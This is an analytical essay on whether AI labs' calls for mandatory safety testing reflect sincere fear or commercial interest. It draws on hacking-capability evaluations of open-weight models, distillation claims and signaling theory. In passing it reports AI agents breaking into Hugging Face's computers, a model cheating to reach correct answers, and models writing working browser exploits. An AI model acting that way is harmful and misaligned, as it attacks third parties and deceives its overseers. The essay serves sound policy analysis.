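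AISI has less confidence in the network comparison because it is based on fewer tests. Its simulated networks also have no staff or software defending them. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly stronger than they appeared in the tests.

Other testers used different tasks. CAISI, the US agency that tests models, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. It had also tested V4-Pro on hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, as reported in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability to place the newer GLM-5.3.

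| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, reported by Signal and Syntax | V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the test, since V4-Pro is five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's mixture. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking, because Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four while AISI's figure for hacking fell. But every estimate in the table is under a year, and few legislatures could pass a testing law and set up an agency to enforce it in that time.

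A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a model four months behind could complete tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model's, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than this trend predicted, so the difference in spring 2026 was probably larger.

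### An ability first seen in April 2026

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, one should have completed it between August and November. AISI avoided predicting this. Its figures came from models that had caught up with the February frontier, and it said it could not tell from them whether open models would repeat April's jump.

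The ability arrived slightly early. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later released the weights. If it kept to its planned date, the lag was a little under four months.

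One success in ten is an easy standard to meet, though. K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The agencies also asked K3 to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average, and K3 for none.

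An attacker may not need a reliable model. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This assumes that the failures go unnoticed. That assumption is easier to meet in AISI's simulation, where setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker.

GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who usually defends open models, agreed that GLM-5.3 had reached that level. Agreement between a competitor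 of Z.ai and a defender of open models is better evidence than either opinion alone.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Barry estimates a gap of six or seven months, which would make GLM-5.3, launched in August, equal to the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun similar progress in December 2025. GLM-5.3 could evidently do some of the things that made Mythos Preview alarming, though it was less skilled overall.

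The closed models had also improved. AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, although AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking. So each time a capability spreads, the labs have a new one to worry about.

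It is less clear how much damage the spread has done. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". In the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. Some people called October's wave of newly disclosed vulnerabilities and reported hacks "Black October". On 30 October Lambert said he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it".

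An experiment at Epoch supports both Lambert's doubts and his nervousness. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. If a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. But as Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it.

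Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. This dispute matters more to whether universal testing is a good policy than to the labs' motives, which depend on what they expected to happen.

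### What outsiders can tell about distillation

Labs make distillation possible by selling access to their models, since any customer could use a model's answers to train a cheaper one. A lab can reduce this risk by selling to fewer customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up revenue.

In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei alleged "industrial-scale distillation operations" by Chinese companies with the backing of an authoritarian state. He said many of these companies release open-weight models. He also said distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would normally allow, and can bring its best models to within a few months of the American frontier. He doesn't think it can help them match or pass that frontier.

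The lab that sells access to a model can best detect distillation, because it can see which accounts ask unusual numbers of questions and what they ask. Outsiders can look for signs of it in the finished model. The Decoder's report on the test of Kimi K3 suggested that distillation might explain why the model was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible, because a company that copies a model through its public version will collect few examples of skills that the public version refuses to show. But K3 would also do badly at exploits if Moonshot had used less computing power or put its effort into other skills.

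The measured lag fits Amodei's "few months", but it doesn't confirm the distillation allegation either, because Chinese developers could have caught up just as far through their own research. To verify the allegation, an outside investigator would need to see Anthropic's account records and preferably those of the accused company. Even good evidence of distillation wouldn't establish Anthropic's motive, because unauthorised copying both spreads dangerous abilities and costs Anthropic sales.

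### Amodei's case for testing every capable model

Amodei wrote the July statement after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

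Of his two main fears, the greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He points out that such a government could keep its best model secret, so rules about open weights would make no difference. The lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may well increase this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on business use wouldn't reduce it, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

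He proposes keeping advanced chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation to address the first fear, and he says the chip restrictions would also help indirectly with the second. For misuse, he wants mandatory tests of hacking, biology and alignment for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous, rather than have anyone assume it in advance.

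His main example is biology. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a defence could take several years to develop and distribute. A lag of a few months would barely help defenders, so his argument for universal testing is stronger for biology than for hacking. But the lag measured in hacking doesn't show how fast biological abilities spread, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

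Amodei concedes that the tests "would need to be global", so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

A test with the same wording for everyone could still treat open and closed models differently. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. If a regulator judged models without those safeguards, an open model and a closed one with the same ability would get the same result. If it judged them as the public would use them, the closed model could pass because of its safeguards, while the open one could fail because users can remove its safeguards. There is a good argument for the second method, since the danger to the public is different, but it would also suit Anthropic commercially.

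### The same lag threatens revenue

A short lag is bad for a frontier lab's business as well as for public safety, because customers soon have a cheaper alternative. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

In AISI's tests, on hacking tasks that both models could always solve, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro only $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. Hacking tasks are not typical of what businesses buy, but a customer who can accept a model a few months behind the frontier may save a lot of money.

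The lag is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two explanations. A lag of four months would alarm a lab that feared the spread of hacking tools about as much as a lab that feared cheap competitors.

The timing of warnings also fits either motive. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He may have been responding to the new danger or to a new free competitor. But Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights, which shows that companies selling closed models were not the only ones concerned.

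### Developers outside American law

A more specific problem for the capability-diffusion reading is that a purely national law, the kind the labs could realistically get, would do little about the danger that Amodei describes. The open-weight models in these tests came from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. A US testing law couldn't stop them from publishing weights in China, and anyone in the world could then download a copy. The law would still bind American developers, including those that release open models and compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

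A lab acting in good faith could answer that a national law is a necessary first step. The US government would find it hard to ask China to test its models while letting American developers skip the tests. American developers might also be the first to reach the next dangerous ability, in which case a US law would cover the first model to have it. These replies are reasonable, but they make the case for a national law depend on an international agreement that may never come.

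The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. A lab would object to that omission if it worried about capabilities spreading or disliked facing reviews that its competitors avoided.

Another difficulty, according to the R Street Institute, is that people could combine several permitted models to reproduce an ability that regulators had restricted. For example, one model might find a flaw in a program and another might write the code to exploit it, even if neither could do both. Testers who examined one model at a time could approve both models. The objection is strongest for work that divides neatly into steps and weaker where the difficulty is keeping a long plan coherent, an ability that AISI's simulated networks test.

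### Trouble inside the labs

The spread of capabilities gives a lab a reason to want other companies' models tested, but it doesn't explain why Amodei and Altman offered to let outside evaluators work inside their own companies. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic examines Anthropic's conduct and can't stop Z.ai from releasing a model.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a better explanation for why a lab would ask for outside testing. The labs' own agents broke into outside computers, such as Hugging Face's. Nobody had stolen, copied or released the models involved, so the danger came from the labs' own work.

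A manager who had been through such an incident might sincerely want outside testing. The staff who designed the safeguards had believed they would work, and they could make the same mistake again. They may also be under pressure to finish a model on time. An evaluator who doesn't answer to the same managers could notice a problem earlier or report one that employees would rather ignore. The motive could also be self-interested, because an outside evaluator could help the company defend itself in court or before Congress after another accident.

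A lab would want evaluators in other companies partly because one lab's agents can attack anybody, including a competitor, and partly because the labs are racing each other.

### Why two labs might both want a limit

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each decide whether to slow down for safety work or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each lab, counting both money and safety. Lab A's number comes first.

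| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B. So both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

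A manager in this position could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is consistent with this position but also with having no wish to slow down.

A binding rule can change the result. If the rule penalizes racing by 2 points, racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, and racing alongside the other lab brings −1 instead of 1. Slowing down is then the better choice whatever the other lab does. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough in this example. Each lab has a reason to ask for a rule that penalizes its own racing, because the rule also penalizes racing by its competitor.

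The labs might slow down without a law if each could see what the other was doing. Companies make this choice repeatedly, so Lab A could slow down for as long as Lab B did and start racing again if Lab B cheated. But training happens in private, and a lab might not notice that its competitor had cheated until the new model came out. Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to detect, which may be one reason Amodei put them first in his plan, before any agreement on pace.

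The dilemma in the table depends on the numbers chosen. A lab that thought the danger was small might prefer both labs racing to both slowing down. It would then have no dilemma and no reason to ask for limits. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who rejects the call to slow down, seems to think something like this about the industry as a whole.

The same table also describes two companies that want to keep their prices high. Both earn more if neither undercuts the other, but each is tempted to do so. So although the race explains why labs might want a limit that binds all of them, the 3 points could represent a safer world, higher profits or some of each.

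An agreement between American labs would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but the measured lags are all under a year. If the American labs stood still for that long and the Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would lose their lead. The Chinese developers might also slow down if they depend heavily on copying, since they would have fewer new abilities to copy. Amodei's support for restrictions on chips and distillation makes sense because a longer lead would give the American labs more time for safety work. It would also give them more time to sell their best models without a cheap alternative.

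## What evidence could tell these motives apart?

A lab that fears an uncontrolled race and a lab that wants higher profits may ask for the same rule. To tell them apart, an observer needs to find actions that probably only one of them would take. It helps to choose these actions before examining the record, because people can fit almost any fact about a company to an opinion they already hold.

### Belief, support and effect

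People who describe a call for safety testing as "sincere" or "insincere" may mean any of three things. Some are asking whether the speaker believes AI is as dangerous as he claims. Others are asking whether he wants a particular rule to pass, and whether the danger is his reason. Critics also use "insincere" for a rule that would hurt competitors and protect nobody, which is a judgement about the rule's effect and doesn't depend on what the speaker intended.

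Whether a lab leader's fear of AI is sincere, why he favours a particular policy, whether he wants it adopted and whether it would work are separate questions that need separate evidence. For example, a chief executive who is terrified that AI will help someone make a biological weapon might ask for a law requiring every developer to hold a licence. Letters he wrote to friends ten years ago could show that the fear is real, but not why he prefers licences to, say, tests of dangerous models. Perhaps his lawyers expect a competitor to fail the application. Or he may praise the bill because he is confident that it won't pass, which would make his support insincere even though his fear is real. The letters also can't show whether licences would prevent an attack.

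The reverse also happens. A manager who thinks the danger is nonsense could support an excellent rule because it will cost a competitor money.

### Whose motive?

The question of what Anthropic or OpenAI "really" wants may have several true answers, because the people involved in a company have different motives. Its founders may have started it out of fear of what AI could do, and some of its researchers may have joined for the same reason. Its lobbyists are paid to get laws the company can accept, and its investors want a return.

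These motives can also diverge over time. Amodei says he left OpenAI because of differences in "vision and approach" and doubts about how responsibly it was developing AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic, which he then helped found, needed a great deal of money. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) trace the labs' conflicts of interest to this need, because frontier research became so expensive that the labs had to include for-profit entities in their structure. They accept that the labs may be arguing for safety in good faith, but think the same arguments could be used to push for rules that limit competition.

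In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address a similar problem between countries, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Theories of such promises usually assume that a country has a fixed "type", either restrained or aggressive. In practice, the people in charge get replaced, and those who stay may change their aims as they gain power. Patell and Guest call this type shift. It can also happen at companies, so even if a founder's promise is honest, investors and the public can infer little from it about the managers who will run the company after it lists its shares.

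An observer should therefore note who said or did each thing, and when. If a founder's essay asks for strict inspections and the company's lobbyist asks a legislator to weaken them, the founder may have lied, been unaware of the request, or lost an argument about it. The essay is better evidence of what he believes, while the lobbyist's request is better evidence of which law the company is trying to get.

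### When words carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why with the example of a company, Rayco, that is hiring a woman named Sally. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low.

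If Sally would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she wants Rayco to know her true ability. She will therefore tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her without proof. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally would like it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

When a lab tells its own engineers about a flaw in a model, it probably believes the flaw is real, because it gains nothing by misleading them. Asking Congress for a rule is weaker evidence that a lab believes in a danger if it would profit from the rule whether or not the danger was real.

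Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed mathematically that cheap talk can convey more when the speaker and listener want more similar things. Suppose the danger from a model is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The lab knows the number and wants the government to believe it is 10 points higher. The government knows the lab wants this.

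If the lab wants the government to believe the danger is 10 points higher than it is, exact figures won't work, because if the government subtracted 10 from whatever the lab reported, the lab would add 20. But the lab can truthfully use two vague words, "moderate" for any danger below 30 and "serious" for any danger above it. The government takes each word to mean the middle of its range, which is 15 for "moderate" and 65 for "serious". If the danger is 20, the lab would like the government to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "moderate". If the danger is 40, it would like the government to believe 50, so it truthfully says "serious". The lab's wish to exaggerate makes its reports less precise, but the government still learns something from them. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, however, no dividing line would give it reason to report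 truthfully, and the government would learn nothing.

The example assumes that the government knows how much the lab wants to exaggerate, which is exactly what people disagree about when they debate labs' calls for safety testing. Readers can reasonably learn something from Amodei's essays if they think the labs' interests are close to the public's, or ignore the essays if they think those interests are far apart.

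A lab's claim is more informative when outsiders can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A lab that publishes a hacking test others can repeat is close to the second case, and the main worry is then which results it left out. Calls for safety testing often mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't. Investigators can check whether a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody can yet check a forecast of what a stronger swarm would do next year.

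Competitors also hear what a lab says in public, so some critics treat similar speeches as a way for labs to coordinate. *Only the illusion of possible collusion?*, a laboratory experiment, gives a reason to doubt this. Players faced a prisoner's dilemma, as in the race between two labs, and could send each other free, non-binding messages. Only players who thought they and their competitor both wanted a joint outcome correctly used the messages to predict the competitor's next move. Speeches may therefore help labs that already want to cooperate, but they are a poor way to organise reluctant ones. Records of meetings or agreements would be much better evidence of coordination.

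### Which costs are convincing

An act can be more convincing than a statement if it is costly, but cost alone isn't enough. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows what else is needed, using an example about education. Less able workers produce 1 unit and able workers produce 2. Employers can't see ability, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't raise productivity in this example, but it costs able workers half as much.

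Suppose employers pay a wage of 2 to workers with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs a less able worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, so that worker does better to skip it and take the wage of 1. It costs an able worker only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so that worker gets educated and employers can tell the two apart. If employers required only 0.8 units, the less able worker would keep 1.2 and would get educated too, so the diploma would no longer distinguish them. A signal works only if imitating it would cost the imitator more than they would gain.

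A costly signal helps tell these motives apart only if it is harder to send for a lab with purely commercial motives than for a sincere one. Giving $10 million to a safety conference doesn't meet this condition, because a lab that expects to earn billions from a favorable law can easily afford it. Letting an outside evaluator publish whatever it finds could lead to lost customers or a lawsuit for a lab that has been hiding lapses, while a lab with good safety practices loses little.

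Letting an evaluator publish freely separates careful labs from careless ones better than it separates honest labs from dishonest ones. A lab could sincerely fear AI but be badly run and anxious to keep the evaluator quiet. Spence notes a similar limit to education as a signal, since it may reveal ability for some jobs and not for others.

Costs differ in when a company incurs them and in whether its later conduct changes the amount. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) combines these two differences into four types. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies them to AI.

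| Type | When the sender pays | AI example from the CSET report |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

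The report also applies the theory to Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner class the lost revenue as an instalment cost. Amodei says the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. How much the delay reveals about its motives depends on how likely a purely commercial company was to wait as well, for instance because its product wasn't ready.

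Quek ran experiments on how each type of cost affects credibility. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made a sender more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments dealt with international politics, and they measured what people found convincing, which may differ from what they should find convincing.

Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about sunk costs. A country that planned to abuse its power would gladly accept them, because it has even more to gain from being trusted than an honest country does. A lab that expected safety rules to give it control of a huge market would have a similar reason to spend money on looking responsible. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. One of their ideas is for a country to place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise.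 A lab could back its safety commitments with money in the same way, though the sum would have to be larger than what it could gain by breaking them.

A public promise constrains a lab only if breaking it would hurt the lab. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that voluntary commitments tend to weaken as competition grows, even when nobody at the company is negligent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly expects voluntary information sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as labs have more to lose by being open (CNAS, 2025). A promise kept when little is at stake is therefore weak evidence of a lab's motives. Stronger evidence would be a lab keeping its promise when doing so means losing a sale or its lead.

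Outsiders also need to know that the company really made the sacrifice it claims. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how companies show good intentions, uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. For example, a lab can say it delayed a model for safety reasons when it was really short of chips. The paper also discusses how a signal's meaning changes once companies are rewarded for sending it. If customers begin to prefer companies that talk about catastrophe, more companies will do so, and the talk will reveal less about each of them.

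### Weighing evidence with odds

In all these cases, evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation of the lab's motives than under another. If a sincere lab and a scheming lab would both have published a safety policy, the policy doesn't help tell them apart, however long and detailed it is.

Intelligence analysts use a procedure based on the same idea, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then looks for the evidence that best distinguishes the explanations. The procedure is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a favoured view (Dhami et al., 2019).

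This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Suppose a lab is either sincere or trying to suppress its rivals, and an observer considers the two equally likely, so the odds of sincerity are 1 to 1. The observer then estimates how probable certain actions would be in each case. A veto here means the lab's power to stop an evaluator from publishing its findings.

| What the lab does | Probability if sincere | Probability if suppressing rivals | Ratio |
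|---|---|---|---|
| Supports an exemption for small developers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Accepts publication without a veto | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Seeks a veto | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The observer updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio. If the lab supports the exemption, the odds rise to 1.33 to 1, a 57% chance that it is sincere. The change is small because a lab that wanted to suppress its rivals might well support the exemption too, either for appearances or because its serious rivals are too big to qualify. If the lab also accepts publication without a veto, the odds triple to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it seeks a veto instead, they fall to 0.67 to 1, or 40%.

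Observers who start with different opinions will end with different ones, but all who accept the estimates in the table should move in the same direction. A sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the lab is sincere, then sees it support the exemption and accept publication, should end at 4 to 9, or about 31%, and still think the lab is probably insincere.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two actions are independent within each explanation, and they rarely are. A lab that wanted to look responsible might adopt both as one publicity plan. Suppose that every rival-suppressing lab that accepts publication also supports the exemption. The probability that such a lab does both is then 0.2, instead of the 0.12 we get by multiplying 0.6 by 0.2. For a sincere lab, the probability is still 0.48. The odds of sincerity are then 0.48 to 0.2, or 2.4 to 1, which lowers the chance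 of sincerity from 80% to 71%.

Repetition makes the error much worse. Suppose one speech about danger favours sincerity by only 1.2 to 1. An observer who counted ten versions of that speech as independent evidence would reach odds of more than 6 to 1, even though the last nine added no new information.

Another difficulty is that the mixed-motive explanation fits most observations. We can add it to the example as a third explanation and give each a starting probability of one third. If a lab with mixed motives would support the exemption with probability 0.7 and accept publication with probability 0.4, the probability of mixed motives is 32% for a lab that does both and 34% for a lab that supports the exemption but seeks a veto. Both figures are close to the starting one third, while the probabilities of the other two explanations change a great deal.

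The mixed-motive reading may be true, but it fits any evidence, so it isn't very useful until someone specifies which interest is involved and which rule it should affect. For example, a lab that sincerely fears biological weapons but depends on selling to businesses might support strict tests for biological risks and oppose a rule that delayed its business products. Evidence could count against that prediction.

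### Seven tests

The table lists what we would expect to see under each reading, limited to things an observer can at least sometimes look up. The entries are tendencies, so a lab can fit a reading without matching its whole column.

| Test | Conspiracy reading | Capability-diffusion reading | Mixed-motive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the speakers form the belief? | After they had a product to protect | Before they had one, with warnings that became more specific as models improved | Before they had one, but the rules they ask for changed as the business grew |
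| Do the labs agree on open models? | Yes, they seek the same restrictions | They agree on testing dangerous models and may differ on how dangerous open ones are | Each lab's position follows its own business |
| Whom would they exempt? | Nobody who competes with them | Developers of weak models, whatever the company's size | Small developers, and activities that matter to the lab |
| Do private drafts match public statements? | No, the drafts aim at competitors | Yes | They share the same aim, but the drafts are milder where the lab would pay |
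| Does support survive when the rule would bind the lab? | No | Yes, if it binds competitors too | Yes, with requests for delays and exceptions |
| May evaluators publish unwelcome findings? | Only with the lab's permission | Yes, except for details that would help an attacker | Yes, but the lab influences the timing and scope |
| What does the lab give up, and can outsiders verify it? | Little, or nothing that anyone can check | Revenue or speed, in ways that others can check | Real sums, up to the point where a competitor would overtake it |

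An essay published before its author had anything to sell is useful evidence of belief, because nobody can go back and change its date. That makes it close to what Spence called an index, which people can't alter, as opposed to a signal, which they can. But it is evidence only of belief, and the author may have chosen a particular rule years later for other reasons.

A lab that fears the spread of dangerous capabilities should want testing for any model that has them, even one made by a tiny company. An exemption based on revenue would leave that model untested. A lab's support for such an exemption counts against the idea that it plans to crush small competitors, but it also fits imperfectly with that fear. The lab may have accepted the exemption as a compromise to get a law passed.

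Private drafts could be the most revealing evidence, but outsiders seldom see them. Suppose a secret lobbying campaign has a 20% chance of leaking. The chance of no leak is then 80% if there is a campaign and 100% if there isn't, so seeing no leak shifts even odds to only 1.25 to 1 against a campaign, which is mild reassurance. An authentic draft that contradicted the lab's speeches would shift the odds much further in the other direction.

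When a lab opposes a rule that would bind it, the reason it gives may be sound. The rule might be badly written or require something no one knows how to do. A useful check is whether the lab proposed another rule that would constrain it about as much. A lab that objects to every version and proposes no alternative is behaving as the conspiracy reading predicts, but it would do the same if it simply disliked regulation.

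A lab's contract with its evaluator is better evidence than its announcement of whether it will allow findings to be published. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that labs currently decide who gets access and when, what information they share, what is in scope and how much of the result becomes public. A lab could give up its veto over publication and still keep embarrassing findings out of a report by preventing the evaluator from testing the areas where they would turn up. A lab can have a legitimate reason to delay publication if the evaluator has found a flaw that hackers could use, but that reason can't justify withholding the evaluator's conclusion permanently.

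The last test needs care, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma may refuse to slow down alone even if its concern is sincere. A refusal would be more revealing if the lab's main competitors had accepted the pause and outsiders could verify it.

### Mistakes on both sides

Releasing a powerful model and holding it back can't both be evidence that a lab is scheming. If the lab must do one or the other, the probabilities of the two add up to 1, whether the lab is scheming or sincere. So if a scheming lab is more likely than a sincere one to release the model, it must be less likely to hold it back. A critic who says that releasing the model shows the lab never cared about safety, and that holding it back is a way to advertise the model's power, has made the suspicion impossible to refute. The critic has to say in advance which of the two would be evidence of scheming.

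*How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, a July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, comes close to this mistake. The writer accuses Anthropic of begging for government intervention to further "its own selfish interests". The harm cited is export controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which followed similar controls on Anthropic. The title suggests that the writer thinks a selfish plan went wrong, which can happen, but restrictions that hurt Anthropic aren't by themselves evidence that it acted selfishly.

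Admirers of the labs make the same mistake if they regard every delay as proof of responsibility and every fast release as a regrettable necessity for staying at the frontier, because they too have stopped learning from what the labs do. Farrell and Rabin think people sensibly respond to cheap talk by starting with the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it, though they note that treating it as noise is always logically consistent.

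Motivated reasoning is harder to detect than lying. People tend to accept arguments that suit them and look for faults in the rest, so an executive can sincerely come to hold a convenient belief. His private messages would then match his speeches. That would suggest he isn't lying, but it wouldn't show that his judgement is reliable. An observer can learn more by checking whether his view of a rule changes when his interests change, or by asking people who know as much as he does and have no shares in the company.

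It is a mistake to judge a claim by its speaker when other people can check it. With a proposed rule, it also helps to see who else is asking for it. During Britain's AI safety summit, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and pointed out that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to intervene. Challengers may have their own reasons to want a rule, but they are unlikely to want to protect the market leader.

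## Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers people who think the labs' warnings are a scheme. He argues that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried as the people who work there, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". He concludes that the suspicions about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture are "clearly false".

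His evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because someone who sincerely believes in the danger can also use it to sell software or shape a law. The first two arguments, however, are relevant to whether the speakers believe what they say.

### Statements from before the labs existed

The evidence of sincere belief is strongest for Amodei. Alexander cites a 62-page strategy debate from October 2013 between Amodei, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry, so he had no product to protect. The debate shows he took the danger seriously enough to discuss it at length, though people also debate dangers they consider unlikely.

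In 2016 Amodei and Paul Christiano, with others, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper about accidents with badly designed AI systems. One problem it described was a machine that earns a high score by cheating, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face ten years later. The paper dealt more with practical failures than with extinction, so it is evidence that both men have long been interested in safety, but not of how likely they thought extinction was.

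By 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, mainly on safety. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley showed OpenAI's executives how a coalition of labs might avoid a "catastrophic" race and eventually work with an international body.

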